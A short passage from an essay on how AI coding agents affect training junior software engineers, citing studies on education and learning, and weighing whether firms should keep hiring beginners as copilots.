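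Universities could do some of the teaching. In *The Rise of AI-Native Software Engineering*, Alenezi (2026) reviews 48 studies and argues that courses should emphasize judgment and verification more than producing code. But a course can't teach the history of a particular bank's systems, which was the knowledge the one-person project relied on most. Hiring beginners also isn't enough if they hand everything to an agent, since Shen and Tamkin's trial suggests they would learn less that way.

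How much a shortage of experienced engineers would matter depends on how quickly agents improve. If agents can soon specify and check work as well as an experienced engineer, a company that trained beginners will have spent money on skills it no longer needs. If they can't, companies will compete for a smaller group of experts, and the strongest engineers' pay will rise. A company that hires a few beginners each year and has them work as copilots loses little if agents improve quickly, and will have people to succeed its experienced engineers if they don't.
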